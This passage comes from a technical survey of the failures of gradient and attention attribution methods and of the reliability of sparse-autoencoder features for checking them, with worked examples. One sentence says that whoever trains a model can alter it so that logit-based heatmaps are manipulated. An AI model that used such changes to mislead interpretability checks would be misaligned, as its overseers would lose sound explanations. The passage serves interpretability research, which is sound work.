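Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them. This made gradient methods look worse, which supports the charge that noise had helped them. The other version randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the heatmap's complexity,

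$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the heatmaps before and after, and ξ is the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range. No method out of ten came first consistently across the models and datasets. Failing a randomisation test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but passing one is weak evidence in its favour.

### Noisy gradients

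The noise that Binder and colleagues describe comes from the gradients. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope jumps wherever two pieces meet. In a deep network, the slope at one point may reveal little about the function's overall direction. A smooth function can behave the same way:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x).$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so for practical purposes it rises steadily. But its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, oscillates between −9 and 11. A saliency score or gradient times input would depend mostly on where in the oscillation the input fell.

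Averaging the gradient helps if the average covers enough of its swings. The exact integrated gradient from 0 to 1 is 1.01. Approximating it with 20 steps gives −0.66, which has the wrong sign, but 1,000 steps give 1.01. Comparing the sum of the scores with the true change in output, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise, would expose the error. Even with unlimited samples, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.001 swings between about −5 and 7, but with σ = 0.005 it stays at 1.

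Kokhlikyan and colleagues reduced gradient noise in Inception by replacing its ReLUs, which have a kink at zero, with a smooth alternative. This lowered the infidelity of the scores. BERT and Llama models already use smooth functions in their MLP layers, so kinks are unlikely to be the main problem there, although depth and attention can still make gradients change quickly. Noise might contribute to the weak results that Arras and colleagues got from gradients on Llama 3.2 1B, but the normalisation layers alone could also explain them.

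### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found scores that change when the model's behaviour does not. They added a constant $m$ to every input and changed the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m.$$

Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (1, 1). The output is 3, and gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1. If we subtract 1 from every input and add 3 to the bias, the same example becomes (0, 0). The output is still 3 and the gradient is still (2, 1), but both scores are now 0.

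Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks that had the same weights and made the same predictions. One read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other read the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical heatmaps for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did not. Integrated gradients did give identical heatmaps when the baseline was a black image, because black shifted from 0 to −1 along with every other value. The researchers then shifted the inputs by a checkered pattern instead. A uniform black baseline does not shift with the pattern, so integrated gradients gave different heatmaps for the two networks with either baseline, and the checks appeared in the heatmap.

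The result is less damaging to integrated gradients than it looks, because a baseline should represent absence. If 0 represented absence before the shift, $m$ represents it afterwards, and moving the baseline to $m$ restores the original scores. The experiment does show that zero doesn't inherently represent absence.

A vector of zeros is a common baseline for embeddings, but attributions measured from it can change even when the model's predictions don't. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so adding a vector $c$ to every token embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves the sum unchanged. GPT-2 also uses its token embeddings to compute logits, but the change adds the same amount to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same. For a target such as a logit difference, however, gradient times input changes from $g_i \cdot x_i$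 to $g_i \cdot x_i + g_i \cdot c$. With $g_i = (0.5, 2)$, $x_i = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, the score rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Integrated gradients with the mean embedding as the baseline would stay the same, because the mean also moves by $c$.

Llama models encode position inside attention, so this exact rewrite is not available for them. Their zero embedding is still an arbitrary point, however.

### Logits that change while the probabilities stay the same

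Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, but changes the gradient of each logit:

$$\nabla_x \tilde{f}_i = \nabla_x f_i + \nabla_x g.$$

Suppose the logit of "Paris" is $2x_1$ and that of "Rome" is 0, so only the first input affects the choice. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient of the "Paris" logit from (2, 0) to (2, 5). The second input now looks more important than the first, although the model still gives the same answers with the same confidence for all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

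Interpreting such a gradient requires knowing what determines $g$. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also reflects how typical the input is of its class. When they trained image classifiers to strengthen this link, the gradients became more informative, and weakening it made them less so. A gradient that looks sensible may therefore reflect what the model has learned about typical inputs more than how it chooses between answers.

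*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a small change to VGG19, an image classifier, that made heatmaps based on logits highlight the top left corner of the image whatever the class. Heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same. Whoever trains a model can use changes like this to manipulate its attributions.

Probabilities saturate, so switching to them is not clearly an improvement. On image models, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient and integration methods located the relevant region better with logits than with probabilities. For a language model, using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because $g$ cancels and there is no softmax to saturate. In the example, the gradient of the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit is (2, 0) both before and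 after the change.

The same flaw affects perturbation methods and deletion tests that track a single logit, because removing a word can change $g$ as well. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### Nonsense that keeps the prediction

If low-scoring words do not matter, deleting them should leave the words that explain the answer. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this with "input reduction" in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. At each step they scored the remaining words with gradient times input and deleted one of the lowest, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model answered questions about a passage, a second judged whether one sentence follows from another, and a third answered questions about an image.

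The models often gave the same answer when only one or two words were left. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still found the correct answer in the passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse with the shortened questions. Their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on questions about passages, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 41% on questions about images. When asked to choose between the shortened questions and random words from the same question, people were almost evenly split.

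Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models. They had never been trained to give low confidence on fragments, so their confidence stayed high when almost none of the input was left. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the gradient ranked "Broncos" lowest. The model gave the same answer without the word, so the low score was correct, even though it looks odd to a person.

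The experiment does show that the scores apply only to the prompt as it stands. Deleting one word can make another matter, as with "superb" and "excellent". Feng and colleagues saw this in real questions. In one, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they deleted a single low-scoring word.

Input reduction also shows a weakness in the sufficiency test, which a method passes if the words it selects preserve the output. A method that selected only "did" would pass, although that word does not explain why the model chose that answer.

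As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy barely changed, and the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. On the other two tasks, the average reduced input grew by less than one word. Today's large language models train on far more varied text than these older models did, so the result may not hold for them to the same degree. Masking words during training, as Guide Labs does with Steerling-8B, also gives a model experience with partial prompts.

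### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid some failures of plain gradients, and people often trust them because their scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property does not make the methods reliable for one common use, predicting how the output would respond if one input changed.

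The theorem covers methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness can be relative to a single baseline or an average over several. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the same score it would get from its own function alone.

There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The possible models must include functions that follow any chosen pattern inside this range and consist of a few straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.

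A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether increasing the input by up to 0.1 would raise the output. One model's output climbs steadily from $f(0) = 0$ to $f(1) = 1$ and keeps rising. Another's also starts at 0, but it climbs to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls through $f(1) = 1$ and keeps falling. By completeness, the score is $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both, although increasing the input raises one output and lowers the other. Conversely, two models can be identical near 1 and get different scores because they differ at 0. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to build the same example for any single input of a model with several.

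Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot tell the two models apart. The theorem expresses this in terms of a test's specificity and sensitivity, which are the chances that it gives the right answer for the worst model of each type:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip has 0.5 for each, and so already reaches this limit.

Dropping the baseline while keeping completeness would still give misleading scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) points out that the scores for a model that always outputs 5 would then have to sum to 5, even though no input affects the output and every score should be 0.

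The theorem applies only to attribution methods that are complete and linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too broad when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It also describes the worst case, so methods could in principle do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether they do, using small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

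Several uses survive:

- Gradients correctly identify whether a small enough change in an input affects the output, if the gradient exists.
- All of these methods are reliable for linear models.
- Complete scores can still divide up the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, provided that nobody reads them as predictions about other changes.
- Running the model on changed inputs answers the question directly.

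The number of trials the last option needs depends on how many inputs can change together. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing an input by up to 0.05 can move the output by more than 0.01, and the output cannot change faster than the input. Five random trials detect such a change at least 92% of the time for a single input, according to Bilodeau and colleagues' formula. For ten inputs changing together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 trials.

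Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for continuous inputs, but they expect it to hold for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. Tokens meet this condition, since a vocabulary contains many thousands of them. We therefore can't rely on a score for "France", computed against a zero baseline, to predict what would happen if "Italy" replaced it.

The theorem does not apply to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's outputs to its internal representations and weights, because the method is neither complete nor linear. Its scores have meaning only relative to each other, so adding 10 to all of them would change nothing the method computes. Falling outside the theorem does not make the method better, and experiments are still needed to test whether its scores predict the effects of changes.

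When inputs are strongly correlated, training can produce equally good models that rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking that orders every pair of inputs can match each of these models and also stay the same across them. This matters more to someone using a model to learn which factors are important in the world than to someone explaining one fixed language model, who does not need the ranking to hold for any other.

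### First tokens, punctuation and chat templates

Attention can also give high scores to tokens with little apparent meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend to some token. In many language models, this is the first token or a delimiter such as a full stop, and these positions are called attention sinks. Their value vectors tend to be small, so the head copies almost nothing from them. The residual stream at a sink often contains a few entries hundreds of times larger than the rest.

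Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to "France", and that their values would add 0.01 and 1 to the target at full weight. The head then adds 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109. Different methods would treat the first token very differently:

| Way of scoring | First token | "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight times value | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention score | −0.089 | 0.089 |
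| Drop in output when attention to the token is blocked | −0.891 | 0.099 |

Raw attention makes the first token look nine times as important as "France", although the first token contributes almost nothing. Methods built on attention weights, such as attention rollout, should have the same error. Value zeroing and versions of LRP that hold the attention weights fixed should largely avoid it, because they account for what the head copies.

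The last two rows are harder to dismiss because the sink changes the size of the output, even though it carries no information about the answer. Blocking the first token sends all the weight to "France" and raises the output from 0.109 to 1. Gradient methods, including AttnLRP, can pick up this effect because they let credit flow through the attention weights. Deleting the first token instead of blocking it may have a smaller effect, since the next token might take over as the sink.

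A high score on punctuation can also reflect information that the model has stored at that position. This may be why Im and colleagues found high scores on indents and line breaks, since they scored the residual stream halfway through the model rather than the prompt's embeddings. A high score on a line break's embedding would mean that the line break itself affected the answer.

Chat templates put fixed marker tokens around each message. If the baseline leaves these tokens unchanged, integrated gradients gives them a score of exactly 0, because the factor $(x_{ik} - x'_{ik})$ is zero. The scores of the remaining tokens then add up to the difference that the user's text makes to the model's output. This is useful for comparing the user's words, but it would hide any effect of the template itself on the model's behaviour.

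### Which failures apply to current models?

The input-shift, logit and impossibility results are mathematically proven, so they apply to any model that meets their assumptions. The evidence from randomised weights, noisy gradients and input reduction comes from experiments on older models, so it is less certain how strongly it applies to current ones.

| Failure | Methods affected | Evidence | What helps |
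|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap survives random weights | Guided backpropagation; integrated gradients and gradient × input if one ignores signs | Image classifiers; integrated gradients passed on BERT | Keeping signs and summing over each embedding |
| Noisy gradients | Saliency, gradient × input | Image classifiers | Averaging over enough points |
| Input shift | Gradient × input; LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline | Digit classifier; algebra extends it to GPT-2 | A baseline that moves with the embeddings |
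| Shared change in all logits | Any method that targets a single logit | Image classifiers; algebra covers any softmax output | Logit differences |
| Input reduction | Gradient × input; sufficiency tests | Text and image-question models from before 2019 | Training on partial inputs |
| Impossibility theorem | Integrated gradients, SHAP | Proof; small tabular and image networks | Running the model on the change in question |
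| Attention sinks | Attention weights and rollout; gradients through attention | Sinks occur in current language models; their effect on scores is inferred from the arithmetic | Following values as well as weights |

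## Are dictionary features sound enough to check attributions against?

Suppose an attribution gives "France" the highest score in "The capital of France is", but no feature for countries is active at that token. The attribution may be wrong, or the dictionary may lack a feature that the model uses. The mismatch alone doesn't show which, so the dictionary needs to be tested first. Such tests are hard to design because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses.

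### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got round this by building artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, to match the data. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

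$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h] \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation.

When every true feature was equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* largest activations, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had decoder columns close to only three of the 3,200 true directions. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

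A dictionary can reconstruct activations without having the right directions. With 3,200 columns in 100 dimensions, many combinations of columns add up to nearly the same vector, and training rewards a close reconstruction regardless of which combination produces it.

The artificial data may be harder than data from a real language model. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, a measurement of one feature includes interference about half as large as the feature's own signal. With 160 active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the interference would be about a quarter as large as the signal. The recovery rates may not apply to language models, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing more than 90% of the true features.

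### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that could learn only in part:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions stay random, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

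The partly random versions came close to the trained SAE on three standard tests. On interpretability, which measures how well a feature's label predicts its activations, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. On sparse probing, which checks whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. Causal editing swaps feature values, for example between "Paris" and "Tokyo", to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. On this test they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

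However, each of these scores comes from whichever partly random version did best on that test. The table gives the full results for BatchTopK SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
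| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single version kept up with the trained SAE throughout. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to another direction that training moves it toward, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves much less room to learn, yet the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this objection weakens the result but doesn't eliminate it.

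On Llama 3 8B, the editing test hardly distinguishes the trained SAEs, which scored 0.53, from one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and scored 0.49. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5.

Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-feature probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs. A feature with a convincing label and a good probing score may still be an artefact, so the label and score alone cannot justify rejecting an attribution.

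### Dictionaries for random models

Another test is to randomise the language model instead of the dictionary, much as Adebayo and colleagues randomised models to test heatmaps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Pythia models are open and range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the largest model, labels for the random copies' features predicted activations about as well as labels for the trained model's features did. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

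A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same token into the same vector each time. An SAE can therefore find features that respond to particular tokens, and these are easy to label. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the label scores fell to near chance, which confirmed that this consistency matters.

The label scores did not capture one difference between the trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high label score is therefore most informative for a feature that responds to many different words with something in common.

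### Different seeds, different features

If a model had one correct list of features, SAEs trained on the same activations should all find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. The study paired the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder rows and the decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared 42% of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

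Many of the unshared features looked sound. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest feature in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

Smaller dictionaries are more consistent across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features match across seeds in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5% in one of 32,768. SAE design also affects consistency. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty than between TopK SAEs.

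In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, though they compared only decoder columns, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features almost always reappeared, but a smaller group almost never did.

Together, the features that failed to reappear covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. For example, two dictionaries might each cover the same plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, with the second set rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction's nearest counterpart then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. An attribution could then match a feature from one run and none from the next. Comparing it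 with the whole group of features would give a more consistent result.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary's size also determines how finely it divides concepts. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. A small dictionary's feature for legal language might have the largest effect on an output, while a larger dictionary might divide that effect among features for contracts, statutes and court rulings, none of which ranks near the top.

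Feature absorption leaves a general feature inactive where it should be active. Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier work: a feature for words starting with "L" is inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Suppose the activation at "lion" is the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single "lion" feature that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of only 1.41.

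If the model then had to name the word's first letter, an attribution would correctly highlight "lion", but the feature for the letter would be inactive because a feature with a different label holds that information. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, which they trained on MLP outputs, but the available measure was mostly used on residual-stream SAEs.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

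Some of what the model uses may not be in any feature. Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAEs, with about 160 features active per token, left 11% to 20% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model and layer. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) replaced Pythia 1.4B's activations with an SAE's reconstructions to measure how such errors affect predictions. The model's loss rose by 8% to 16% across three layers, although they had trained these SAEs only briefly.

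A small reconstruction error can still have a large effect on one output. If the activation is (4, 2), its copy is (4, 0), and the average activation is zero, the copy leaves out only 20% of the squared length. But if the target depends only on the second entry, all of the activation's contribution passes through the reconstruction error and none through the features. An attribution could then be correct even though no feature supports it.

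### Features that mostly detect tokens

Even in a well-trained dictionary, many features are devoted to particular tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that this happens because common words and phrases occur far more often in the training data than any complex pattern. In GPT-2, the last three tokens also largely determine the activation, so an SAE can easily lower its error by memorising common words and phrases. They estimate that in one widely used GPT-2 dictionary, 35% to 45% of features mainly rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

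Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that researchers might take for signs of reasoning. From each dictionary they chose the 100 features whose activations best separated step-by-step solutions from ordinary web text. In 30% to 78% of these features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, the 30 strongest tokens accounted for more than half of the total activation. These percentages apply only to the selected features.

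They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning. In their main experiments, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, counting even small rises. A feature that seemed to represent reconsidering an answer might simply respond to the word "wait".

Ma and colleagues show how sparsity can favour such cues. Suppose every solution adds 1 to a direction for "wait". The reasoning also has length 1, but it is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty lowers every activation by 0.2, to a minimum of zero, "wait" keeps 0.8 and the reasoning disappears, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.

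Some features did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to find counterexamples for 248 of these, either text without reasoning that activated the feature or a paraphrase of a solution that did not activate it. None of the features passed this test. But the test was strict, and a capable model with up to ten attempts may find counterexamples to almost any simple label. The result is evidence against single features that track reasoning, but reasoning could still be spread over many features.

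In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much narrower definition. They counted a feature only if its strongest activations came mostly from one complete word, with a clear gap between the highest activation and the next. They found only 364 such features across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, 91% of them in the first layer. That total equals 1.48% of the size of one layer's dictionary, and the corresponding figure for Gemma 2 9B is 0.14%. These results differ greatly from Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate partly because the narrower definition excludes features that respond to several common words.

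Cho and colleagues also tested whether token features affect the model. They chose features whose decoder direction closely matched one token's embedding. They then subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the logit of the matching token. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and dictionary, the logit fell significantly more than it did for random features of similar strength.

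The effects were often small. The average drop was 0.52 for features that detect numbers but 0.06 for those that detect ordinary nouns, and only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Part of the drop also arises because the Gemma models, like GPT-2, compute logits from their token embeddings, so subtracting a direction close to a token's embedding tends to lower that token's logit. Cho and colleagues controlled for this using features equally close to an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

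The test also measures only the chance that the feature's own word comes next. It can show that the "France" feature affects the logit of "France", but an attribution for "The capital of France is" would need to explain the logit of "Paris", which the test does not measure.

The results also varied between collections of dictionaries. In the two Llama-based models, the token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value 96–98% of the time after an ablation, which suggests that other features carried the same information. In Gemma 2, the figure was 62–71%. The models and the dictionaries both differed, so it is unclear which caused the gap.

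### Why token detectors agree with almost any attribution

With a detector for every common word, a dictionary would agree even with random attribution scores. A detector for "France" is active wherever "France" appears, so an attribution that ranks that word first matches an active feature. An attribution that wrongly ranked "The" first would also match an active feature, the detector for "The".

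Comparing the features' effects instead of their activity helps. If removing the "France" feature lowers the logit of "Paris" and removing the "The" feature does not, that favours an attribution that highlights "France" over one that highlights "The". In early layers, though, this adds little to an ordinary deletion test. Cho and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.67 between the direction of a single-token feature and the embedding of its token, so removing the feature is much like removing the word.

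Features that depend on context provide a better test. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe feature is one example, since an apostrophe alone does not activate it. Dooms and Wilhelm designed an SAE to learn more features of this kind. It adds a stored vector for the current token to the reconstruction, so the features only need to represent what the context contributes. Fewer than 5% of its features responded to any single token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 for TopK SAEs, although the sample is too small to be conclusive.

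### When a feature should count

Some features are sound. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that reappeared in at least 95% of their SAEs did much more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many features that reappeared in at most 5%. They removed more of the non-recurring features because those are active less often. Labels for the recurring features also described phrases and meanings more often, and 11% of them mentioned substrings, compared with 39% for the non-recurring features.

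Researchers have also used features to steer models, although simpler methods did better on the AxBench benchmark. Steering shows that a feature's direction affects the output, but not that the feature's label is right. When Ma and colleagues amplified one supposed reasoning feature in Gemma 3 12B, the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%.

These results suggest several conditions that a feature should meet before it counts against an attribution:

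- It reappears in dictionaries trained with other seeds, or belongs to a group of features that covers the same region each time.
- Its activation depends on context. Inserting its strongest tokens into unrelated text should not be enough to activate it, and a paraphrase with the same meaning should not silence it.
- Removing it from this prompt changes this target more than removing random features of similar strength does. The ablation should subtract only the feature's own contribution and leave the reconstruction error in place, as Cho and colleagues did.
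- The disagreement does not appear just as often with a partly random dictionary or with random token scores.

An inactive feature is weaker evidence than an active one, because another feature may have absorbed it or the information may be in the reconstruction error. If "France" has a high attribution score but no country feature is active, one should first check whether the other active features or the error carry the effect of "France" on the output.

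## Which input tokens switch a dictionary feature on?

The token where a dictionary feature is most active may not be the token that caused it to activate, because attention carries information forward from earlier positions. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is often active on "and", "our", "in" and "the" in passages about anatomy. The feature responds to the medical context before these words and helps the model name a body part, such as "knee" after "flexion in".

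Suppose an attribution gives "flexion" the highest score for the output "knee", and "flexion" switches on a "knee" feature at another token. That feature supports the attribution, but someone who checked only the features active at "flexion" would miss it. Comparing attributions with features therefore requires knowing which tokens switch a feature on, as well as the token where it is active.

The most direct way to find the tokens that switch a feature on is to make the feature's activation at one position the attribution target. One can then delete tokens and measure how the activation changes, or compute its gradient with respect to the token embeddings. The gradient should start from the value before the ReLU, because after the ReLU an inactive feature has a gradient of zero. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) uses standard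 attribution methods to carry scores from SAE features back to tokens. These scores have the same weaknesses as other attribution scores, including saturation and sensitivity to the choice of baseline. With a transcoder, much of the calculation reduces to addition.

### Adding up what a feature receives

A transcoder feature's value before the ReLU is a bias plus the dot product of the feature's encoder direction $w$ with the residual stream at the same position, just before an MLP layer. The residual stream is a sum, so each term adds separately to this value if we treat the normalisation divisor as a constant.

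Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give formulas for two of these parts. An earlier transcoder feature $i$ at the same position, with activation $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot w).$$

An earlier position $s$ contributes through an attention head that writes to position $t$:

$$A_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top} w\big) \cdot h_s.$$

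Here $A_{ts}$ is the attention weight, $h_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$ before the head's layer, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value matrix, which maps the source vector to the head's output at the destination. The bracketed expression is the direction at the source position that the feature responds to through this head.

For example, suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and a feature at "is" has encoder direction (2, 1) and a bias of −0.8. The residual stream has two entries, and a single head in the first layer swaps them as it copies, so the feature's encoder direction is (1, 2) when traced back through this head. The head's attention weights from "is" are 0.5 on "The", 0.1 on "capital" and 0.4 on "France". One feature from the first layer's transcoder is also active at "is", with an activation of 0.5 and a decoder direction of (1, −0.4).

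| Source | Vector | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France", through the head | (0, 2) | 0.4 × 4 | 1.6 |
| Earlier feature at "is" | (1, −0.4) | 0.5 × 1.6 | 0.8 |
| "capital", through the head | (1, 0.5) | 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 |
| "The", through the head | (0, 0.1) | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "is", its own embedding | (0.05, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bias | | | −0.8 |
| Activation | | | 2.0 |

The feature is active at "is", which contributes 0.1, while "France" contributes 1.6. The earlier feature contributes 0.8, which we still have to trace to input tokens. If that feature has encoder direction (0, 5) and no bias, its whole activation of 0.5 comes from "capital" through the same head. "Capital" then contributes 1.0 in total, 0.2 directly and 0.8 through the earlier feature. Dunefsky and colleagues repeat this step backwards through the layers, keeping only the largest contributions each time.

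In later layers, $h_s$ already contains information from earlier positions, so the second formula gives the contribution of position $s$, which can differ from the contribution of the token at that position. Computing the token's contribution also requires splitting $h_s$ into its parts.

The size of a source's contribution also doesn't show how necessary the source is when the total barely clears the threshold. With a bias of −2.7 instead of −0.8, the activation would be 0.1, and removing any one of the five sources, even "The", would switch the feature off.

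A feature that adds its inputs and then applies a threshold can detect only some combinations of tokens in a single step. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a feature meant to detect sums equal to 5. The pre-threshold values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if the feature is active on both correct sums, it must also be active on at least one of the wrong ones. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, and the path from tokens to a general "sum" feature has at least two steps.

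In the first formula, $d_i \cdot w$ depends only on the trained weights, so only $z_i$ changes between prompts. For SAE features on either side of an MLP, however, the derivative of one with respect to the other passes through the MLP and changes with the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. That result does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

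### Attribution graphs

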